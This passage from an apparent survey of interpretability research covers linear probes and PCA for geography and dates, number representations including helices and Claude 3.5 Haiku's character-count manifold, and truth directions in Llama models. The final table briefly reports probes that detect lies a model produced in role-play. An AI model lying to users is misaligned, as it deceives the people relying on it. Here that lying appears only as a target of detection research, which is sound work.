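If places typically lie 10 degrees from the centre of their country, and the whole dataset has a standard deviation of 40 degrees, a probe that puts every place at its country's centre gets an $R^2$ of $1 - 10^2/40^2$, or about 0.94. The real probe's 0.911 is therefore compatible with a model that represents only which country each place is in. Country membership can't explain the probe's 0.864 on the US dataset, where every entry has the same country, but the same argument applies with states in place of countries.

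Gurnee and Tegmark used block holdouts to separate the two possibilities. They trained a series of probes, each time leaving out every place in one country, and tested each probe on the country left out. For the other datasets they left out a state, a New York borough, a century of deaths, a decade of releases or a year of headlines.

They scored these tests by proximity error, because a 500 km error matters more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the fraction of all entries whose predicted positions are closer to the place's true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

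| Dataset | Block seen in training | Block left out | Advantage over chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |

The last column compares each score's distance from 0.5 before and after the block was left out. Most of that distance remains for the world map, but little remains for New York. The New York test is also harsher, though, because leaving out one of five boroughs removes much more of the map than leaving out one of many countries.

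Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probe put countries and states left out of its training. The predictions lay in the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong distance. From this they conclude that relative position generalises, while the probe memorises absolute position. They suggest that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe learns from the labels how to convert these to degrees, but they call the results only weak evidence for this.

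The holdout counts against the simplest country-feature account, in which each country has its own direction, unrelated to all the others. With no Portuguese places in the training data, the ridge penalty would set the probe's weight on the Portugal direction to zero, because a nonzero weight would add to the penalty without reducing training error. The probe would then place Portuguese towns at the average of the training data and would not move them towards Iberia.

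This test can't rule out a hierarchy of labels, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. Suppose each activation contains one feature for the country and another, equally strong, for the region, and the training data include four countries from one region, all about the same distance $y$ west of the map's centre. With a small penalty, ridge regression picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data, so it minimises $r^2 + 4c^2$ subject to $r + c = y$, where $r$ is the weight on the region and $c$ the weight on each country. The solution is $r = 4y/5$. A fifth country from the region, left out of training, has no country weight, so the probe places it four-fifths of the distance west, on the correct side but too close to the centre, even though the model in this example has only yes-or-no labels.

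The holdout scores therefore leave open whether the model has continuous coordinates or many overlapping regions. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the representation's natural form is between the two, a hierarchical mesh in which the model represents a place as a combination of its nearest reference points at several scales. They expect larger models to have more reference points and finer scales. They also suggest examining training checkpoints to see whether a model first acquires separate features for membership of each place and later arranges them into a coherent geometry, and whether this happens suddenly or gradually.

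A latitude probe could also be the sum of one direction for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes with one whole type of entry left out at a time. The probes mostly carried over to the missing type, which suggests that the model encodes location for cities and natural features in a similar way. The main exception was entertainment, but the probes still predicted the order of release dates well there, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the predictions were shifted by a constant. Songs, films and books come from different periods on average, and a probe trained without one type can't be fitted to that type's offset.

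### Principal components of the same activations

Gurnee and Tegmark used PCA to shrink the probes and so make memorisation harder. They projected the activations onto the $k$ largest principal components and trained each probe on only those $k$ numbers. They repeated this for a range of $k$ and compared each score with that of the full probe. With $k = 10$, a latitude probe has ten weights and a constant, which is far too few to memorise the latitudes of tens of thousands of places.

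Gurnee and Tegmark scored these small probes with both $R^2$ and Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order. A probe that put every city in the right order from west to east but squeezed the map to half its width would have a perfect Spearman correlation and a mediocre $R^2$. As $k$ grew, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than $R^2$. They infer that location and date account for enough variance to appear within the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the remaining components to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

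This is better evidence than the map that geography is prominent in the activations, since PCA finds the components without using the labels. But the combination of components was still fitted to the labels, and information about broad regions would be enough to produce a good rough order. Part of the order could also come from the type of entry. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in their data than any other country, so a component that separates stations from everything else would carry some information about latitude.

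A handful of components was not enough because, as mentioned earlier, the first several separate the types of entry. A plot of PC1 and PC2 coloured by continent would mostly have shown clusters of these types instead of a map.

### "World model" in the first version and the third

Gurnee and Tegmark reframed their result between the first version of the paper, from October 2023, and the third, from 2024, the year it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Both abstracts begin with a debate over whether language models learn only an enormous collection of superficial statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark described the alternative as "a world model" in the first version and as "a set of more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world" in the third, and claimed evidence for it in both.

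The closing claims changed too. The first abstract ends by supporting the view that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The last sentence of the third begins "While further investigation is needed" and claims that models have rich representations of space and time and the "basic ingredients of a world model".

The datasets of places and dates and the main probing results are the same in both, so mainly the interpretation changed. The later wording fits the evidence better, since a probe cannot show that the model has an account of how the world works and uses it. The opening contrast between coherent representations and statistics is still loose, because a model could learn an accurate arrangement of cities from statistics about which words occur together.

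### Marcus and Davis

That possibility was central to an early criticism of the paper by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who accepted the results but rejected the interpretation in a newsletter post of October 2023. He argued that a correlation between some internal quantity and location does not show that the quantity represents location, and is no substitute for a causal model that can support inferences about new questions. He pointed to the many North American cities that the map puts in the Atlantic.

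Marcus also denied that the finding was new. Texts about Texas mention both Dallas and Austin, and researchers had extracted rough geography from such patterns with much simpler methods in 2009 and 2017. The natural-language researcher Sebastian Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, likewise found a map-like representation not very surprising given older word embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark did cite earlier work of this kind, including a 2021 study by Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, who found limited geographic information in smaller language models and more in larger ones. Gurnee and Tegmark say they confirmed this trend with models 100 times as large and ten times as much labelled data. Only the increase in model size concerns the language model, since extra labels also help a probe learn geography for itself. The most relevant test of Marcus's point is how well the same probes do on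 static word embeddings.

The misplaced cities are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. If the world probe's error in longitude is 30% of the spread, and the spread is, say, 70 degrees, a typical error is 21 degrees, or about 1,800 km at the latitude of New York. The errors also tend in one direction. When an activation contains little information about a place, a ridge probe predicts something close to the average of its training data. For a dataset drawn from English Wikipedia, with many places in both North America and Europe, that average probably lies well to the east of America, so the probe would place obscure American towns in the Atlantic. The dots there could therefore come from the model's ignorance of a town or from the way the probe handles uncertainty, even if nothing in the model represents the town as being in the water.

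Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus quotes in the post, proposed a more useful test, which is to ask the model for the distance between a city that the map misplaces and one that it places correctly. If the model works out distances from the map's coordinates, its answer should reflect the map's error. For example, if the probe put Newark, New Jersey, at 50°W instead of 74°W, the distance to London would shrink from about 5,600 km to 3,900 km, and a model that used the map should give something near the lower figure. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that it would not, and said he would count that as evidence that the model does not use the map.

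If the model made the same errors as the probe, that would strongly support Gurnee and Tegmark, because it is hard to see why else the errors would match. A correct answer would be harder to interpret. The model might have memorised the distance, as Davis would expect. Or it might represent Newark's position correctly in its own coordinates, with the probe converting them badly, which is the kind of failure the block holdouts suggest. The test would therefore need many pairs of cities whose distances are unlikely to appear in any text.

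Llama-2 may not have been good enough for such a test. In preliminary experiments, Gurnee and Tegmark found that their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they could reason in several steps. They say this complicates any experiment on whether the models use the features. It also gives some support to Davis's scepticism, because a system with a usable map should easily be able to tell which of two cities is further north.

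Davis also pointed out that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no indication that the two ends meet. Fiji, near 178°E, and Samoa, near 172°W, are ten degrees apart, yet their target values differ by 350. This is true of the map, but the straight line comes from the targets Gurnee and Tegmark gave the probe. A linear probe trained on longitude would produce a flat map even if the model's representation were round.

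Suppose a model encoded longitude $\theta$ purely as a position on a circle, by the two numbers $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. For places spread evenly around the globe, the best linear probe would predict $\theta$ as $2\sin\theta$ (in radians), with an $R^2$ of $6/\pi^2$, or 0.61. The score on a real dataset would be higher, because real places are scarce near the 180-degree line, where the fit is worst. A flat map with a good score therefore doesn't show whether the model represents the Earth as flat or round. A better test would be to train probes to predict the sine and cosine instead, and check whether Fiji and Samoa come out as neighbours when both are left out of training.

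These objections rely on a stricter idea of what a world model is. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives a formal definition close to what Davis demands. It treats a network as a function from inputs to outputs, for instance from a robot's sensors to its motors. The network uses a given world model only if that function can be split into steps that pass through an intermediate space corresponding to the model. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes establish this sort of correspondence between activations and geography, but they don't show that the output depends on it. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this, which is why they then looked for individual neurons that read from or write to the probe's directions.

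## Number: lines, logarithmic scales and helices

Researchers plotting how language models represent numbers have found a straight line, a line on which large numbers crowd together, a set of circles, and a curve that winds through six dimensions. The results differ even though numbers have an obvious order, which ought to make them easier to plot than truth or place. The researchers studied different models, but much of the disagreement comes from which numbers they chose and how they projected the activations.

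### Number lines in ALBERT

In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) drew number lines from eight versions of ALBERT, an older family of language models. The versions differed in size and training length. They used each token's embedding, the fixed vector the model looks up before any layer runs, so the surrounding text had no effect.

PCA on 42 ALBERT vectors, for the numerals 0 to 20 and the words "zero" to "twenty", gives two long clusters in the first two components, one of numerals and one of words. In both clusters, the values run mostly in order and increase in the same direction. PCA did not use any information about which word goes with which numeral, so the parallel rows are good evidence that ALBERT encodes size similarly for "7" and "seven".

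The points begin to bunch up above ten. The numerals from 1 to 100 trace a horseshoe, a shape that PCA produces from many kinds of smoothly varying data. Larger numbers are again closer together, and round numbers are nearer the middle. The words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" fall in the right order along PC1 in all eight models, with the shortest gap between "hundred" and "thousand". This fits a logarithmic scale, because a thousand is ten times a hundred, while each later number is a thousand times the one before it.

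Wennberg and Henter suggest that word frequency may be responsible, because small numbers and round numbers are more common in text. A model that has seen few examples of 83 and 84 may have learned little that distinguishes them. Marks and Tegmark left small numbers out of their truth plots because of similar crowding in LLaMA-13B.

### PCA and partial least squares

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing between number representations. They sampled numbers from 1 to 20 and from windows of 40 numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt contained three random numbers, each set equal to itself, followed by the number under study and an equals sign. They recorded the activation at that last equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model then repeated correctly.

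They projected these activations onto one axis in two ways. One was PCA, and the other was partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method that looks for a direction with both high variance and a high correlation with a target, here the number itself. For centred activations $X$, target $y$ and a direction $w$ of length one, PCA maximises $\text{Var}(Xw)$, while PLS maximises

$$\text{Cov}(Xw, y)^2 = \text{Var}(Xw)\cdot\text{Corr}(Xw,y)^2\cdot\text{Var}(y).$$

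Ordinary regression maximises the correlation alone, so PLS is a compromise between PCA and a linear probe. The first PLS direction $w$ is proportional to $\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(y_i-\bar y)$, the sum of the centred activations, each weighted by how far its number lies from the average.

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured order with Spearman correlation. To measure spacing, they averaged the projected positions in each group of numbers and fitted the gaps between successive averages to $\alpha\beta^i$, where $i$ is the index of the gap. $\beta$ is 10 if position is proportional to the number, since each gap is then ten times the one before, and 1 if position follows the logarithm, since the gaps are then equal. A value below 1 means that the projection compresses large numbers even more than a logarithm would.

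| Model | Order, PCA | Spacing β, PCA | Share of variance on PC1 | Order, PLS | Spacing β, PLS | R², PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 14.87 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
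| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 1.93 | 0.68 |

PCA shows stronger compression than PLS in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that fitting to a target pulls the PLS projection towards the actual values and distorts the spacing, whereas PCA has no target and keeps the relative spacing of the activations.

For example, suppose a sample has equally many numbers around 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Their average is about 2,800, so the formula for $w$ gives the four groups weights of roughly −2,770, −2,680, −1,780 and +7,220. PLS therefore moves the largest group far from the others, which raises $\beta$, and gains almost nothing by separating 10 from 100. A projection that separated only the largest group from the rest would have an $R^2$ of 0.99. This may be why PCA orders the numbers better than PLS in four of the six models, although AlQuabeh and colleagues credit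 PLS with better order as well as a better fit.

In the table, the $R^2$ for PLS is a share of the variance in the numbers, while the PCA figure is a share of the variance in the activations, so the higher PLS figures don't mean that PLS fits the activations better. The figures for the two methods also mostly come from different layers, because AlQuabeh and colleagues report the highest-scoring layer for each method. PC1 contains only 31–60% of the variance in the activations, so the spacing along it may differ from the spacing in the full space.

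As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random letter strings that took up about as many tokens as the numbers. They assigned each letter a fixed random value and read each string as a base-26 number, which gave them an order to test and a target for PLS. PC1 explained 16–24% of the variance for the letter strings, less than for numbers in every model. They conclude that numbers lie along a line in a way that random strings do not.

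The other measures separate numbers from letters less clearly. On PC1, the letter strings score 0.89 for order in both Pythia and Mistral. In Pythia, their spacing (0.53) almost matches that of the numbers (0.54). With PLS, letter strings score between 0.81 and 0.93 for order in all six models. Length can explain much of this, since a longer string has a larger value in base 26. Length could also produce a logarithmic number line, because a numeral gains one digit with every factor of ten. A model that encoded only the number of digits would space the groups of numbers about equally, with $\beta$ close to 1.

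### Logarithmic distances and linear probes

Zhu and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2025). According to Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), they trained linear probes and found that linear targets predicted probe accuracy better than logarithmic ones. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that these probes failed to recover exact values, especially for long numbers, and that Zhu and colleagues suggested the models might use a stronger non-linear encoding.

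Cacioli, an independent researcher, argues that the logarithmic and linear findings are compatible. He measured distances between activations in the full space instead of along one component. He put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five carrier sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and calculated the distances between all 325 pairs. He tested whether these distances followed the difference between the two numbers or the difference between their logarithms. The logarithmic version fitted better at all 16 layers in the second half of both main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At the best layers in Llama, it explained 83–88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14–32% for the linear version.

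Cacioli also separated the contributions of size and numeral length. Log-magnitude accounted for 55–63% of the variance in the distances, and digit count for 8–15%. This largely answers the worry about length, at least for numbers up to 1,000, because digit count can't explain why 20 is closer to 30 than to 90.

He also found logarithmic distances for durations and lengths, but these are harder to interpret because he wrote the quantities in mixed units, from seconds to a year and from metres to kilometres. He found that the same quantity written in two different units was less similar than two different quantities in the same unit. Part of the apparent scale may therefore come from the order of the unit words.

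Cacioli argues that a linear probe can succeed on a logarithmic encoding because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches. This is true over a narrow range, but it is not enough over a wide one. If a model encoded $\log n$ along a single axis and nothing else about $n$, the best linear probe for $n$ would have an $R^2$ of about 0.80 for the numbers 1 to 99, falling towards 0.75 as the range grew.

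A better reason both findings can hold is that a probe can combine many axes. If the activations also vary with the square of $\log n$ along a second axis, the limit of $R^2$ for a wide range rises from 0.75 to 0.94, and with the cube along a third it rises to 0.98. A curve through a few dimensions can therefore have logarithmic distances and still allow a linear probe to recover evenly spaced values. Cacioli's probe had an $R^2$ of 1.0 at every layer, but he attributes this to fitting 4,096 weights to 26 numbers.

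In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes on models with 7–8 billion parameters to predict $\log_2$ of a number from the last token of its numeral. On synthetic questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, the best probe for Mistral-7B reached an $R^2$ above 0.998. On numbers in real scientific papers, $R^2$ was 0.51, and the median relative error rose from 2.3% to 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces.

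Probes transferred poorly between notations, even within the synthetic questions. A probe trained on ordinary numerals had an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an $R^2$ of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. The probe trained on both had a near-perfect score, but it could have learned weights that combine two partly separate encodings, so its score doesn't show that the model has one common direction for size. ALBERT's parallel rows are better evidence of a shared direction, but they cover only small numbers and compare numerals with words, not two numeric notations.

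A model's representations of numbers it has to recall can be even less orderly. AlQuabeh and colleagues asked models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, and fitted PLS to the activation at the question mark. For birth years, the order score was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. For populations, it was just over 0.6 in both models.

### Digits and helices

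A model might also encode a number digit by digit. Levy and Geva argued for this in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). According to AlQuabeh and colleagues, the paper's circular probes recovered individual digits accurately but did worse on larger numbers. In this encoding, each digit has its own circle with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, so 23 is a 2 on the tens circle and a 3 on the units circle.

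When each digit is represented as a point on a circle, 9 is next to 0, and no axis runs from small numbers to large ones. A linear probe could still partly recover the values of the numbers 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.63 from the tens and units circles alone. If each digit had its own separate direction instead, the probe could recover the value exactly by giving each tens digit ten times the weight of the same units digit, much as a probe could produce a good map from country labels. A perfect probe score therefore can't show that a model represents a number's overall size.

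In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the representation of numbers as a line combined with circles. They studied GPT-J, and to a lesser extent Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded GPT-J's activations after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360, each of which is a single token. PC1 was close to a straight line from 0 to 99 and jumped sharply at 100.

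They then treated each coordinate of the activation as a signal that changes as the number increases, and used a Fourier transform to look for repeating patterns. Strong patterns appeared with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A period of 10 corresponds to the units digit and a period of 2 to whether the number is odd or even. They added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T,\qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right],$$

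where $C$ is a matrix, fitted by regression, that places these nine coordinates in the activation space. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring: the number moves along the axis as it goes round the circle. With four periods, it describes four circles that share one axis, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

The next table gives the coordinates before $C$ stretches them, for 23, for its neighbour 24 and for 33, which is ten further along.

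| Part of the helix | 23 | 24 | 33 | Distance, 23 to 24 | Distance, 23 to 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 23 | 24 | 33 | 1 | 10 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.81, −0.59) | 1.18 | 0 |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, 0.95) | 0.62 | 0 |
| Period 100 | (0.13, 0.99) | (0.06, 1.00) | (−0.48, 0.88) | 0.06 | 0.62 |

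Adding ten takes a number a whole number of times round the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so 23 and 33 fall on the same point of each circle, while 24 falls on a different one. On the linear axis and the large circle, 23 is closer to 24 than to 33. Which of the two looks closer to 23 therefore depends on the axes a plot uses. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods are larger, so the real distances differ from those in the table.

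The PC1 line and the circles both come from GPT-J's activations, but the circles are a supervised projection, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted $C$ to functions of the known numbers. They report that holding some numbers out of the fit made no meaningful difference, and they tested the helix by patching it into the models during addition. The evidence for the period of 100 is weaker than for the shorter periods, because it completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, and a straight trend or a slow bend would also appear at that frequency. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they were cautious about low frequencies but included this one because it was strong and our number system is base 10.

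For two-digit numbers, the helix is close to the digit account. The circle of period 10 is the units circle. The circle of period 100 resembles the tens circle, but it turns 3.6 degrees from 29 to 30, while the tens circle jumps 36 degrees. The main difference is the linear term, which gives the helix an overall direction from small to large.

The helix is also partly compatible with Cacioli's distances, because the small circles would have been hard to detect with the numbers he used. Of his 26 numbers, 16 end in zero, and all of these coincide on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. He planned to look for periodic structure only if the smooth models fitted badly, and they fitted well enough. The spacing is harder to reconcile, because the helix's linear term is evenly spaced and GPT-J's PC1 was roughly straight up to 99, a range over which a logarithm bends visibly. The two studies used different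 models and layers, so the models could really differ.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the number of characters since the last line break, which never appears in the text itself. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that predicts them well has to tell when the next word won't fit. The model must keep track of the count itself because its input tokens aren't marked with their lengths.

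Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly. In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last one, about the element with atomic number 13, has reached 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, and the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

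A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model represents the count along a single line. They averaged the activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. The first six components together explained 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three, a more complicated twist.

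Chance differences between the averages would not place neighbouring counts next to each other along a smooth curve. Gurnee and colleagues also found the curve without fitting anything to the counts. They had trained a sparse dictionary, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ten of these features responded to character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. Together, the ten features closely reproduce the curve.

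"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" gives two reasons for representing the character count on a curve. First, 150 positions on a straight line would need either a very long line or gaps so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts, while a curve can keep them apart without very large activations. Second, a linear operation can rotate a curve, while within a single line it can only stretch or shift. The model uses this rotation to compare the count with the text's line width.

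They then tested whether the model uses the curve.

- **Removal.** They set the activations to zero along the top components of the averaged activations, in one early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. They compared the result with the removal of random subspaces of the same size.
- **Substitution.** In the aluminium example, they subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count $c$, so that $a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$ at the final token. They did this in three neighbouring early layers and made a matching change at the token before. Changing only the six plotted dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

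The substitution is the stronger evidence because it moves the activation from one point on the curve to another and changes nothing outside the six dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that, at each line break, the model stores the width of the line that has just ended, on a curve similar to the one for the count. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the two curves so that a count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can. Their combined output forms a curve in two dimensions, and substituting points on that curve also changed whether the model broke the line.

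In the last step, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues fitted this boundary to averaged activations and applied it to real text, it ranked a random line-break position above a random other position 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account of the heads further by inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where counting might restart, and some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". Inserting it disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect were mostly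 common in code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, without interventions. The best probe scores ranged from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B. In every model except GPT-2, the first three components explained at least 93.9% of the variance between the averages, so the curve was simpler than in Claude. In the three strongest models, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, and T-Tech had wrapped the text at 150. This period probably reflects the range of counts in the data, unlike the period of 10 in GPT-J, which repeats many times within the range.

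### Ordered, evenly spaced or decodable

"Linear" can mean more than one thing for number. In a plot, the weakest sense is that the numbers lie in order along an axis, as small numbers mostly do in ALBERT. A stronger sense is even spacing, where equal differences between numbers correspond to equal distances in the activations. Numbers up to 99 are roughly evenly spaced along PC1 in GPT-J, but Cacioli's distances in Llama and Mistral do not show even spacing.

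The third sense requires only that a linear probe can recover the value. The activations themselves need not lie along a straight axis or be evenly spaced. The probe combines dimensions into its own axis, so it can recover the count in Claude from a twisting curve. A more evenly spaced PLS line is likewise poor evidence that the model itself spaces numbers that way.

Decodability is also weak evidence of what a model can do with a number. Yuchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations at the end of their comparison questions. In all seven open models, the classifiers identified the larger number at least 93% of the time, but the models themselves, after one worked example, answered correctly only 50–70% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the classifier was right 96% of the time and the model 50%, which is no better than guessing.

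## Truth: tests on negated sentences, new topics and other models

True and false statements could form separate clusters because of a feature that matches truth only in the sentences Marks and Tegmark plotted. A direct test is to take the direction that separates true from false statements in one dataset and use it to classify statements from another. If the direction represents truth, it should still work when the topic, wording or grammar changes.

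Such tests use two scores. Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe labels correctly, and it depends on both the probe's direction and the threshold between true and false. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the direction. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect direction gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. A value near 0 means the direction separates the classes cleanly but points the wrong way.

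### Probes that fail on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small neural network, to recognise true statements from a language model's activations. It could classify statements on a subject left out of its training, but every training statement was affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested this kind of probe on statements containing the word "not". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports in its literature review that accuracy fell by roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

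A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even if the model has a truth direction, because the probe can fit its training data equally well by relying on how closely the terms in a statement are associated instead of on whether the statement is true.

Methods that use no truth labels are even less constrained to find truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) at least uses pairs of statements with opposite truth values, which PCA does not. CCS looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. The procedure doesn't favour truth over other features that differ within the pairs, and Marks and Tegmark mention that CCS probes have generalisation problems similar to those of Azaria and Mitchell's probes.

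### The mass-mean probe

The direction of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe is the mean activation of the true training statements minus that of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

With centred activations, the probe labels a statement true when $\theta\cdot x$ is positive.

The usual alternative is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the training statements. Marks and Tegmark note that these weights can differ in direction from truth. Suppose that truth shifts activations along a horizontal axis, and an unrelated feature shifts them much further along an axis at 45 degrees to it. If the unrelated feature is equally common in true and false statements, it shifts both means equally, so the mass-mean direction is exactly horizontal. The logistic regression direction would be nearly perpendicular to the unrelated feature, which keeps that feature from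 interfering. This direction classifies the dataset better, but it is about 45 degrees away from truth.

A mass-mean probe can make the same correction by scoring statements with $\theta^T\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the true and false groups. Marks and Tegmark prove that, for normally distributed groups with the same covariance, this gives the direction that logistic regression would find with unlimited data. They applied the correction only to held-out statements from the training dataset. For other datasets they used the uncorrected probe, because a correction for one dataset's interfering features may not suit another dataset.

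### Transfer in the Llama-2 models

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, on the city statements plus their negations, on "larger than" statements, and on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together. They used mass-mean probes and logistic regression, plus CCS where they had pairs of opposite statements. They then tested each probe on all their other datasets.

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish–English translations correctly with all three methods. The two topics have almost nothing in common, so a direction for "the first number is larger" would be useless for deciding whether "silla" means "neighbor".

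However, a direction that tracks how probable a text is would also do well on the translations, where truth correlates at 0.95 with the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the statement. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another set of probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text without any truth value. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

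These probes were accurate on the translations, so accuracy on that dataset alone can't show that a probe detects more than probability. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. The correlation between truth and log-probability is −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated translations, because a model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on city statements and their negations did well on negated translations, so they can't have been relying on probability alone.

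Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer for both topics. For the cities, most of the gain was on negated translations, so the probe may have learned something specific to the word "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements is more informative, because neither dataset resembles the others or contains a negation.

The earlier equation with a truth vector $f$ and an association vector $g$ shows why training on statements and their opposites helps. The difference in means between true and false statements is $2(f+g)$ for affirmative statements and $2(f-g)$ for negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained on equal numbers of both gets the average, $2f$, because $g$ cancels. Any other feature whose relationship to truth reverses between the two datasets cancels in the same way, even if the researcher doesn't know what it is.

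Probes also transferred better in the larger models. Mass-mean probes were less accurate than the other two kinds in Llama-2-7B, but about as accurate in the 13B and 70B models.

### One direction that holds and one that flips

Bürger and colleagues fitted two vectors to activations from Llama-3-8B: a general truth direction ($t_G$) and a polarity-sensitive one ($t_P$) that reverses under negation. They tested both directions on each topic after fitting them to the other topics.

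The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. This accounts for Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, and the $t_P$ part shifts its scores the wrong way when a sentence contains "not". A direction that Bürger and colleagues trained on affirmative city statements generalized to affirmative scientific facts but not to negated statements.

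They also built a classifier from the general direction and another direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, so that the threshold could differ between the two kinds of sentence. They compared this classifier with other probes on new topics and on lies the model generated in role-play.

| Accuracy on | Truth-and-polarity classifier | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
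| Topics left out of training | 93.9% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 84.8% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 93.8% | 79% | 90.5% | 73% |

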